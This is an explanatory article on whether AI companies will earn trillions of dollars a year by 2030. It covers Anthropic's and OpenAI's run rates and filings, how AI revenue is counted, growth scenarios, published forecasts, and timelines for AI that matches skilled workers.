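# Will AI earn trillions of dollars a year by 2030? Why AI forecasters and economists disagree

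## The prediction of trillions in AI revenue before 2030, and how such revenue is counted

Companies that build artificial intelligence earn money mainly by selling access to it. People pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and businesses pay according to how much text their software sends to a model and gets back. AI revenue means the money that customers pay for AI models and for services built on them. It excludes the chips and data centres that AI companies buy. By late 2026 two of the leading sellers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were each earning revenue at a rate of tens of billions of dollars a year. Forecasters disagree sharply about how far such sales can rise by the end of the decade. They also disagree about how much richer AI will make the economy as a whole, which depends on more than AI revenue because a technology's effect on growth can be much larger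 or smaller than what its makers earn.

The best-known forecast of trillions in AI revenue comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. On 13 February 2026, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he found it hard to see how there "won't be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030".

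### Two curves

Amodei's argument builds one exponential trend on another, starting with AI capability. He expects AI to reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning systems that match Nobel laureates in intellect and can do digital work through the same screens and programs that people use. He gave 90 percent odds that this happens within ten years, and had a hunch, closer to 50/50, that it takes only one to three.

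Adoption comes later, at its own pace. A large company that wants Anthropic's coding tool has to clear it with lawyers, pass security checks, find the budget and roll it out to thousands of developers, which takes months even when everyone is keen. Amodei therefore expects AI to spread "not infinitely fast", but still faster than any earlier technology. His main evidence for that speed was Anthropic's own revenue, which had grown roughly tenfold a year for three years.

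In the slowest scenario Amodei still found plausible, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when revenue has reached the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Businesses then take two more years to put it to work, and revenue reaches the trillions in 2030. Going from $200 billion to $2 trillion in two years requires growth of a little more than threefold a year. That is near the bottom of the three- to tenfold range that Amodei thinks a product that good could achieve even at that size, though he concedes that nobody has ever grown that fast at that scale.

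A lot rests on those two years. Elsewhere in the conversation Amodei was openly unsure about them: the trillions might follow the technology by one year or by two, and he could stretch the wait to five, though he was sceptical that it would take so long. Put a five-year wait after a 2028 arrival and the date becomes 2033. "Before 2030" is roughly what comes out when one adds up his best guesses, and his stated uncertainty allows for later dates than that. (Even the two-year version gets there in 2030, strictly speaking, and not before it.)

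Amodei planned his spending with the same doubt in mind. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a lab has to order computing power before it knows how much it will sell. He told Patel that he could not order $1 trillion a year of computing power for 2027, because misjudging growth by a single year would bankrupt the company.

Patel suggested that someone who buys so cautiously might as well believe the trillions are ten years away, and Amodei replied with his prediction. Patel himself doubted the models' capability. Employers pay people something like $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI that could do the work should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it can read a company's files in minutes. Patel suspected that if firms aren't replacing that labour, the models lack something, probably the ability to learn a job over months as people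 do. Amodei answered that broad training and what a model picks up from the material in front of it would be enough for trillions in revenue, even without that ability.

Many economists are sceptical for other reasons: they expect businesses to reorganise slowly around AI, as they did around earlier technologies, and they expect modest gains in output once that happens. Slow adoption bears directly on Amodei's second curve, but modest output gains matter less to it, because an economist could accept his forecast of trillions in sales and still expect ordinary economic growth. Anthropic has since been more guarded than its chief executive was in February. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, notes that the company warned in its share-sale filing that growth may slow sharply.

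### Run rate and recognised revenue

AI companies usually announce their sales as a run rate, which is the revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a full year. Recognised revenue is the amount a company books under accounting rules for services it has already delivered. The two figures can be far apart when a company is growing quickly.

Anthropic recognised $16.956 billion of revenue from July to September 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This was slightly more than the preliminary figure of $16.8 billion in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). Four quarters at that level would make $67.8 billion a year, but Anthropic put its run rate on 31 October at about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*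 (EconoTimes, 2026).

Growth is enough to explain the difference. The midpoint of the quarter falls in mid-August, while the run rate reflects October, two months later. Sales had risen 47 percent between the second quarter and the third, so a further 19 percent in two months would be a slower pace.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who learned from an unnamed source how Anthropic calculates its run rate. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies one month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two results. A lab that sold $4 billion of usage in 28 days and $1 billion of subscriptions in a month would have a run rate of 4 × 13 + 1 × 12, or $64 billion, though it had taken in only about $5 billion. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cautions that its run rate is based on internal data that no outsider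 has verified, and that it is neither revenue under US accounting rules nor a forecast.

Run rate has matched the accounts so far, at least in the one case where a comparison is easy. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $47 billion. Its accounts later showed revenue of $11.555 billion for the second quarter, which is centered on mid-May, or $46.2 billion a year. Some people had dismissed the company's numbers as untrustworthy. Willison (2026), in a post from the week of the announcement, replied that misleading investors about them would be securities fraud and that the accounts would come out soon anyway.

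The choice of measure matters more for a forecast with a deadline. If sales grow steadily by a factor *g* each year, the revenue of a calendar year equals the run rate on its last day multiplied by (1 − 1/*g*) / ln *g*. That multiplier is 0.61 for threefold growth and 0.39 for tenfold growth. An industry that tripled its sales every year and reached a run rate of $2 trillion at the end of December 2029 would have earned only about $1.2 trillion during 2029. With threefold or tenfold growth, the revenue of the past twelve months reaches a given level about five months after the run rate does. Amodei didn't specify which measure he meant.

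Companies also differ in how much they record as revenue when another company sells their product. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, because it considers itself the seller and the provider its agent. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* puts that share at 20 percent for sales through Microsoft's cloud, so the same $100 would add $20 to OpenAI's revenue.

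Accountants accept both treatments, and the distortion is smaller than in the example because only part of each lab's business goes through partners. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by 6 to 10 percent. In September, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion, so that adjustment would have narrowed the gap from $25 billion to between $19 billion and $21 billion.

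### What goes into the total

Adding up revenue across a whole industry creates a worse problem, which analysts call double counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law firm pays $100 for a program that drafts contracts. The program's maker pays $60 of that to a lab for the use of its model, the lab pays $40 to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays $25 to a chipmaker. The four companies report $225 in sales between them, with the $25 for chips counted four times, but the only customer outside the chain has paid $100.

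In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Philipp Dubach (2026) estimated total AI revenue without double counting. The AI sales that large companies had disclosed, as annual run rates around the start of 2026, added up to about $386 billion. Roughly $250 billion of this went to chip makers, whose customers were largely cloud companies already in the total, and removing it left about $131 billion. About $11 billion of Microsoft's AI revenue came from reselling OpenAI's models and was also counted in OpenAI's revenue, and about $7 billion of Amazon's overlapped with Anthropic's in the same way. After further adjustments for server makers and for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, Dubach arrived at $123 billion. He considers anything from $100 billion to $135 billion defensible.

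Dubach compared that range with three widely cited estimates for 2025, from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and the market researchers IDC and Gartner. The highest figure is 40 times the lowest.

| Estimate | Amount for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | US companies' spending on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code), from a survey of 495 decision-makers |
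| Dubach's sum of sellers' run rates | $100–135 billion | Worldwide AI sales by labs, cloud companies and software firms, after removing overlaps |
| IDC | $307 billion | Companies' worldwide spending on AI software, services and the hardware bundled with them, including older kinds of AI |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | Nearly everything with AI in it, including phones, personal computers, servers, chips and consulting |

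Dubach stresses that none of these is a mistake, since each measures something different. But little of Gartner's total is the kind of product Anthropic or OpenAI sells. The largest item, at $298 billion, is smartphones with generative AI features. Services come to $283 billion, servers to $268 billion and chips to $209 billion. Generative AI models account for $14.2 billion, less than 1 percent of the total.

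By Gartner's definition, AI revenue had already passed $1 trillion in 2025, and a month before Amodei spoke, Gartner forecast $2.5 trillion for 2026. Amodei can't have been using that definition, because his slow case has revenue only in the low hundreds of billions in 2028. His prediction makes sense only if he meant something close to Dubach's measure, which counts what customers pay for models and the services built on them.

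Dubach also computed a stricter figure, counting only sales that companies had broken out in securities filings or stated in dollars on calls with investors. That came to between $63 billion and $73 billion, compared with more than $690 billion of capital expenditure (spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets) by the largest cloud companies in 2026. His scepticism is more financial than the economists', and he set a test for it. He would drop the concern if the strict figure reached $200 billion by the end of 2026, and consider it confirmed if the figure was still under $150 billion at the end of 2027. When he wrote in May 2026, he excluded all of Anthropic's sales because the evidence for them was its executives' statements. The company's filing has since provided stronger evidence.

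### How much money "trillions" is

"Trillions" could mean $2 trillion a year or $10 trillion, which are very different outcomes. If revenue doubled every year from Dubach's figure of $123 billion at the start of 2026, it would reach about $2 trillion by the end of 2029. It would have to triple every year to reach $10 trillion by then.

World GDP, the value of all final goods and services produced worldwide in a year, is roughly $120 trillion. Patel puts wages at about $50 trillion of that, a round number. Walmart and Amazon, the largest companies by revenue, each took in roughly $700 billion in their last full financial years.

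| | $2 trillion a year | $10 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with world GDP | under 2 percent | about 8 percent |
| Compared with world wages | 4 percent | 20 percent |
| Compared with Walmart or Amazon | about 3 times as large | about 14 times as large |

These percentages give only a sense of size. GDP counts only what each firm adds to the things it buys from others, so $2 trillion of AI sales would not mean $2 trillion of extra GDP. The comparison with wages matters most to the forecast. At $2 trillion, AI companies could sell mostly to firms that want to make existing staff more productive. It is hard to see who would pay $10 trillion a year unless AI were doing a large share of the work people are now paid to do, or a great deal of work that nobody does now.

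The prediction also covers the whole industry, not just Anthropic. Amodei did not say so in the sentence itself, but he kept turning the conversation from his own company to the industry. He expects three or perhaps four firms to share the market for models, much as a few firms share cloud computing today. If four firms split $2 trillion equally, each would have $500 billion in annual revenue, less than Walmart. If three did, each would have about $670 billion, close to Walmart's revenue. At $10 trillion, each of four firms would have more than three times the revenue of any company today.

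## How fast AI companies' sales have grown, and what happens if the growth slows

The tenfold annual growth that Amodei cited is that of Anthropic alone, which began far behind OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate was about $87 million in January 2024, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and $1 billion at the end of that year. It reached $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. OpenAI had the bigger business until this year and grew more slowly, but its run rate still tripled, from $13 billion in August 2025 to just over $40 billion a year later.

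Some of Anthropic's growth may have come at OpenAI's expense, so the two labs' combined sales are a better guide to how fast demand is rising. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) added them up in *An update on AI's most important number*, an opinion piece for the research institute Epoch AI. Combined sales tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The labs' combined growth sped up as they got bigger, although technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

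| Run rate, in billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1 | about 6 | about 7 |
| End of 2025 | 9 | about 21 | 30 |
| August 2026 | 65 | just over 40 | 105 |
| Autumn 2026 | 81 (31 October) | about 50 (30 November) | about 131 |

(The OpenAI figures in the top two rows are what remains of You and Bye's totals after subtracting Anthropic's.)

Anthropic made its accounts public on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares, and they show the same steep rise. Recognised revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times the 2024 figure, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The quarterly figures that Rijo reports from the filing imply revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the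 third. Even if the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, eleven times as much as in 2025.

In September some reports put Anthropic's run rate above $100 billion, but the accounts rule that out. Ehsan calculates from the filing that it was about $71 billion on 30 September, and Anthropic's own figure a month later was only $81 billion. The quarterly total was also too low. At $100 billion a year, Anthropic would have taken in more than $8 billion in September. It was already taking in over $5 billion a month in July and August, so the quarter's total would have been at least $19 billion, but it was $17 billion. The two labs' combined sales had passed $100 billion by then, and someone may have mistaken the total for Anthropic's share.

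### What happened to OpenAI's $70 billion

OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish because the company is private and won't say how it calculates its run rate. In early October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. The press had widely reported $68 billion two months earlier, so the new figure looked like a cut, and technology shares fell. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the $68 billion included partner sales in full, as Anthropic's figures do, while the $50 billion included only OpenAI's share of them. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI still expected $70 billion for the year, according to Yana Rozhdestvenskaya (2026) in the newspaper *Kommersant*.

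By that explanation, OpenAI changed how it measures sales but kept the same outlook. This probably accounts for most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. If OpenAI's own share was just over $40 billion in August, as You and Bye report, partners would have had to keep more than $25 billion a year for the total to reach $68 billion. Dubach had put Microsoft's resale of OpenAI models at only about $11 billion around the start of 2026. Roughly $70 billion is therefore on the high side for OpenAI, though it is the figure to compare with Anthropic's $81 billion if both are to include partner sales.

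In December, news emerged of a shortfall in OpenAI's revenue that no accounting choice explains. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. The run rate had hardly moved in two months and was about 20 percent below OpenAI's internal forecast, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion.

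### The slowdown since the summer

Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and 1.5-fold from the second to the third. Even the slower rate, if it continued, would multiply revenue by about five in a year. The slowdown was sharper in the run rate, which rose by 38 percent in the two months to the end of July, by about 9 percent in the next two, and then by 14 percent in October alone.

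In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blames the weak summer mostly on the models. Users disliked several releases of Claude Opus, Anthropic's main line of models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again by the end of the year. October's figures support that prediction so far, although one good month can make a run rate jump.

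The two labs' combined total rose from $105 billion in August to about $131 billion by the end of October. That is 25 percent growth in roughly three months, or 2.4-fold growth in a year if that pace continued. From January to August, the total grew at a pace of more than sixfold a year.

Anthropic warned investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. The summer's figures are better evidence than this warning, which is weak by itself because companies selling shares list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, and because no company could grow tenfold a year for long.

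### From $151 billion to trillions

Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's roughly $70 billion add up to about $151 billion. To reach $1 trillion in three years, by the autumn of 2029, the labs would have to multiply their sales by about 1.9 every year (the cube root of 1,000/151). To reach $2 trillion, they would have to multiply them by about 2.4 every year, which is the pace they have kept up since August.

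| Growth in each of the three years | Starting from $151 billion | Starting from $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3×, 3×, 3× | $4.1 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| 2.4×, 2.4×, 2.4× | $2.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 3×, 2×, 1.5× | $1.36 trillion | $1.18 trillion |
| 2×, 2×, 2× | $1.21 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
| 2×, 1.5×, 1.25× | $0.57 trillion | $0.49 trillion |

Changing the starting point shifts the results by about 15 percent, far less than changing the growth rates does. The results are also run rates, so revenue for calendar year 2029 would be lower.

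In the normal course that You and Bye sketch for a maturing industry, sales grow 3×, then 2×, then 1.5×, before growth settles at 20 to 30 percent a year. The first three years' growth is 200, 100 and 50 percent, so the rate halves each year. Growth in the bottom row also halves each year but starts at 100 percent. The only difference is whether sales triple or double next year, but tripling leaves them 2.4 times as high by the end. They are 1.5 times as high after the first year, and the rest of the gap comes from higher growth rates in later years. If growth does halve every year, the labs need to multiply their sales by about 2.6 in the next year to be on course for $1 trillion, and by more than 3.5 for $2 trillion.

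Next year matters a great deal even without the halving. If the labs only double their sales, to $302 billion, they would have to grow 2.6-fold in each of the following two years to reach $2 trillion, speeding up at a size where companies normally slow down. If they triple their sales to $453 billion, 2.1-fold growth in each of those two years is enough. If their sales grow only 1.5-fold, they would have to triple them in each of those two years.

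Google is a useful comparison for how fast growth slows, because it was one of the fastest-growing companies of its generation. It more than doubled its revenue in 2004, to $3.2 billion, and then grew by 92, 73, 56 and 31 percent in the next four years. Until the financial crisis of 2008, its growth rate fell by a bit more than a fifth each year, much more slowly than halving. If the AI labs' growth rate fell by a quarter each year, sales that tripled next year would reach about $2.4 trillion by late 2029, and sales that doubled would reach about $0.8 trillion. But Google is an optimistic comparison, because it is a famous success and in 2004 it had a fiftieth of the sales that Anthropic and OpenAI have now.

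These calculations leave out the industry's other sellers, whose revenue also counts towards Amodei's trillions. The research firm Exponential View, quoted by You and Bye, estimated that the entire generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, about twice the two labs' sales. If the labs keep half the market, the industry will reach $2 trillion when their sales reach $1 trillion, which requires growth of 1.9× a year.

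That one-half share is unreliable, though. Dubach's total for the start of 2026 was $123 billion, when the two labs were selling at a rate of $30 billion a year. If the two estimates were comparable, everyone else's sales would have grown only from $93 billion to about $95 billion in eight months, during the biggest AI boom yet. More likely, the estimates cover different sets of products, and the labs' true share of the market is very uncertain.

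### One growth spurt or many

A new product's sales often follow an S-curve. They start slowly, climb steeply as the product catches on, and level off once most of the likely buyers have it. An industry can keep growing longer than any of its products if sales of a new product take off as sales of the last one level off, a pattern called stacked S-curves.

You and Bye suggest that the 2026 surge in AI sales, this time from coding agents, may repeat the one that followed ChatGPT. GPT-3, the model OpenAI sold before ChatGPT, brought in tens of millions of dollars a year at most. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's sales more than tenfold, to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents, which are programs that use a model to write and change software with little supervision, became good enough for serious work around the time Anthropic released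 Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If most of the companies that want a coding agent now have one, growth could slow as quickly as it did after ChatGPT.

It is unclear how much of the surge came from coding agents. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the company's biggest source of growth, and says its run rate passed $2.5 billion in February. Anthropic's total run rate at the time was between December's $9 billion and early April's $30 billion, so Claude Code made up between a twelfth and a little over a quarter of it. Coding's total share must have been larger, because other firms pay Anthropic to run their coding tools on Claude, but a good part of the revenue still came from other uses.

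Customers can also leave quickly. OpenAI told investors that its run rate grew 77 percent in the third quarter, when Anthropic was struggling. In October Anthropic's run rate jumped by $10 billion while OpenAI's stayed flat, which the Wall Street Journal partly blamed on a poor reception for GPT-6.2. This looks a lot like the same buyers moving to whichever lab has the better model at the time. Such switching makes each lab's growth a bad guide to the industry's, so OpenAI's flat October does not show that demand for AI has stalled. Some of the spending may also have gone to Google, whose latest model has been gaining market share, as Forlini notes.

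You and Bye, however, raise the possibility that AI differs from earlier industries because the product keeps gaining new abilities. They split revenue growth into diffusion, meaning more people taking up what already exists, and progress, meaning models that can do new things. Diffusion slows markedly after a few years, but growth from progress can continue for as long as models keep improving. If each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve, an AI that could handle large projects from start to finish, or office work outside programming, would set off another surge like this year's, and the slowdown since August would be a lull between two surges.

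Anthropic's filing shows net revenue retention of about 900 percent at the end of September, according to Rijo. This means that customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. For most software companies, 120 percent is very good. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was twelve times that of a year before. If the two figures cover roughly the same business, customers from a year earlier account for about three quarters of Anthropic's sales.

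So most of the growth came from companies that had already adopted Claude and then used it more, which doesn't fit well with a simple picture of a product spreading from firm to firm. Better models are a natural explanation, but the same firms may also have been giving the tool to more of their staff. That is diffusion within the company, and it will run out as all diffusion does. The retention figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Customers who have multiplied their spending by nine also can't do so many more times before it becomes a large item in their budgets. Anthropic bills much of that spending by usage, so they can cut it without cancelling anything.

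You and Bye offer a rough test for the coming year. If benchmark scores and sales both keep rising quickly and the two labs' sales pass $300 billion a year by August 2027, they think AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving then, because wider adoption of existing models would be enough. To reach $300 billion, sales would have to roughly triple from this August's level. At the pace since August, they would reach roughly $250 billion. You and Bye don't say when AI would become a trillion-dollar industry, so passing the test would support Amodei's forecast of trillions but wouldn't settle whether they arrive before 2030.

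### Published forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

Most published forecasts from banks, analysts and the labs are well below Amodei's. They cover different companies and years, so they are easiest to compare by the yearly growth each one requires from autumn 2026.

| Forecast | Covers | Amount | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | AI industry, 2030 | $975 billion | about 1.5× |
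| PitchBook | Anthropic, 2030 | $345–450 billion | 1.5× to 1.6× |
| Anthropic's earlier projection | Anthropic, 2028 | about $195 billion | about 1.7× |
| Amodei, at the low end of "trillions" | AI industry, end of 2029 | $2 trillion | about 2× |

The figure for Citi assumes that the bank counts about the same market as Exponential View. If Citi's definition is broader, the required growth is even lower. The data company PitchBook (2026) calculated what Anthropic would have to earn in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation from earlier this year, so its figure is not a prediction. The Anthropic projection comes from Morningstar, whose analyst notes that a run rate of $65 billion was already a third of what Anthropic had projected for 2028. Anthropic made that projection before this year's surge and may well expect more now.

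Over three and a third years, a market growing 1.5× a year grows about fourfold, while one growing 2× a year grows tenfold. Even the lower rate, sustained for four years from a base of $200 billion, is far beyond what You and Bye regard as normal for mature technology companies.

Past forecasts have more often been too low than too high, at least for Anthropic. For the second quarter of 2026, it projected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The actual figures were $11.6 billion and $974 million. That forecast was fairly easy to make, because a company knows a lot about a quarter that ends within weeks. Amodei made a riskier one in December 2025, when he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". Anthropic was ahead by the end of October 2026, whether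 or not one counts the sales of OpenAI's partners. The clearest example of a forecast that was too high is OpenAI's target for November, which it missed.

Forecasts that simply extend the trend have a mixed record. At the end of 2025, assuming that the two labs would quadruple their sales again gave a forecast of $120 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed that about two months early. The following August, sales were growing more than sixfold a year. Extending that rate gave a forecast of nearly $170 billion by the end of October, but the labs reached about $131 billion.

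## How soon AI could do most skilled work

AI sales can keep doubling only if customers keep finding more work for AI to do, so a revenue forecast usually includes a forecast of how much paid work AI will be able to do. The world's wages total roughly $50 trillion a year, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales equal 0.3 percent of that. Annual sales of $2 trillion would equal 4 percent, so AI would have to do 4 percent of paid work if it cost as much as human workers.

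AI will probably sell for less than the labour it replaces, because employers would otherwise have little reason to switch. If AI does a share *s* of the world's $50 trillion of paid work, at a price that is a fraction *p* of the wage, its revenue is $50 trillion × *s* × *p*. At a quarter of the wage, $2 trillion in revenue requires AI to do 16 percent of all paid work. At a tenth of the wage, it requires 40 percent, or $20 trillion worth, which may be most of what the world's office workers earn. These shares would be lower if AI also earned money from work that nobody was paid to do before. Still, the lower the price of AI, the more a forecast of trillions in revenue depends on whether and when models can do most skilled work.

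### Why Patel thought it was far off, and then changed his mind

Patel (June 2025) argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that people are useful at work mainly because they get better at it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.) He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as picking good clips from a transcript. A new employee might start at that level too, but would soon learn what he liked. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and even odds that by 2032 it would learn an office job as well as a person does.

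Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) made the argument from wages that he would later put to Amodei. He used the labs' low revenue as evidence that their models were much less capable than office workers. He said this revenue was four orders of magnitude below office workers' wages. The gap was closer to a factor of a thousand, since the labs' sales were about $30 billion a year and office wages were in the tens of trillions.

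This argument depends on companies adopting a capable AI quickly. Patel defends that premise with a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a truly humanlike AI should find useful work almost at once, as skilled immigrants do in a new economy. But employers already have contracts, payrolls and managers for people, while an AI agent needs new permissions and controls. The comparison is a good reason to expect fast adoption, but it doesn't rule out the delays that Amodei described, so low revenue could result from either weak models or slow adoption.

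Patel also pointed out that the labs were paying for custom training exercises in which AI systems practised using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. The labs wouldn't need these exercises if their systems could soon learn on the job. Nor could they build one for every small skill a job requires, such as recognising a certain type of cell on slides prepared by one laboratory's method. He thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years, and expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, not trillions. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI were more than halfway to $200 billion.

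By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind about the dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2024 models could barely solve high school competition problems, but in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. He also cites the labs' own figures on how much they use AI. Over the summer, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

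Patel changed his premise about AI research. In December he thought it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build one that had it. He now thinks that AI research rewards persistence and the ability to combine known ideas, and that models have just shown both in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either, and that AI labs care far more about whether a training recipe works than about whether it adds to theory.

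Patel (2026) still held, in a reply to readers later that month titled *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that today's models are less productive at work because they learn poorly. But he now expects AI research to remove that weakness within years, so his old forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 rests on a view of progress he no longer holds.

### What the forecasters put dates on

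The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a similar revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones, one for AI research and one for skilled work in general. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported progress towards the company's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

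The researcher Ege Erdil and a panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute give much later dates. Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and the institute polled its panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with a tested record of unusually accurate predictions.

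| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| The same | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | About even odds within one to three years, 90% within ten |
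| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. AI could replace AI researchers, who work on computers and can measure their results, years before it outdid good professionals in every office occupation. That second milestone isn't reached until AI outdoes them in the last remaining occupation. Full automation is harder still if it includes physical work. The panel also answered assuming that its milestone will arrive this century.

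Comparing median forecasts can exaggerate how much two people disagree. Erdil's median is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Both also estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20 percent and Kokotajlo more than 50, which both considered a fairly small difference.

But different milestones can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's. An AI that can automate all white-collar work and beat top experts at nearly everything would come close to the panel's definition or exceed it. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of such an AI before 2028, while the panel's median is around 2050.

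The panel answered about six months earlier, and forecasts moved a lot in 2026. Kokotajlo's best guess for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that a lab would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). He changed it partly because the measured trend was faster and partly because a new Claude model impressed him enough to lower his bar for the milestone. By August his median was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland's median was still January 2030, with a 10 percent chance that the milestone would take until after 2070.

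Kokotajlo's date moved about two years earlier in eight months. A similar shift would move the panel's date only to the late 2040s, so the timing of the survey probably explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest is disagreement about how far progress in coding and mathematics will carry over to other work. This disagreement matters less for revenue than the dates suggest, because AI could earn trillions of dollars long before it outperforms good professionals in every occupation. A panelist who answered 2050 could still accept Amodei's forecast if they expected AI to do a modest share of the world's work at a good price.

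### The evidence for short timelines

Much of the evidence for the early dates comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives a model tasks that skilled people have also done, and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

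Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027. A year later it would be about 2,700 hours, more than a working year.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift any forecast date by only about four months. The true doubling time could be different if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

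Long tasks have been a weak spot in METR's testing. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took eight hours or more. That month, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her guess much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though METR measured it on harder tasks.

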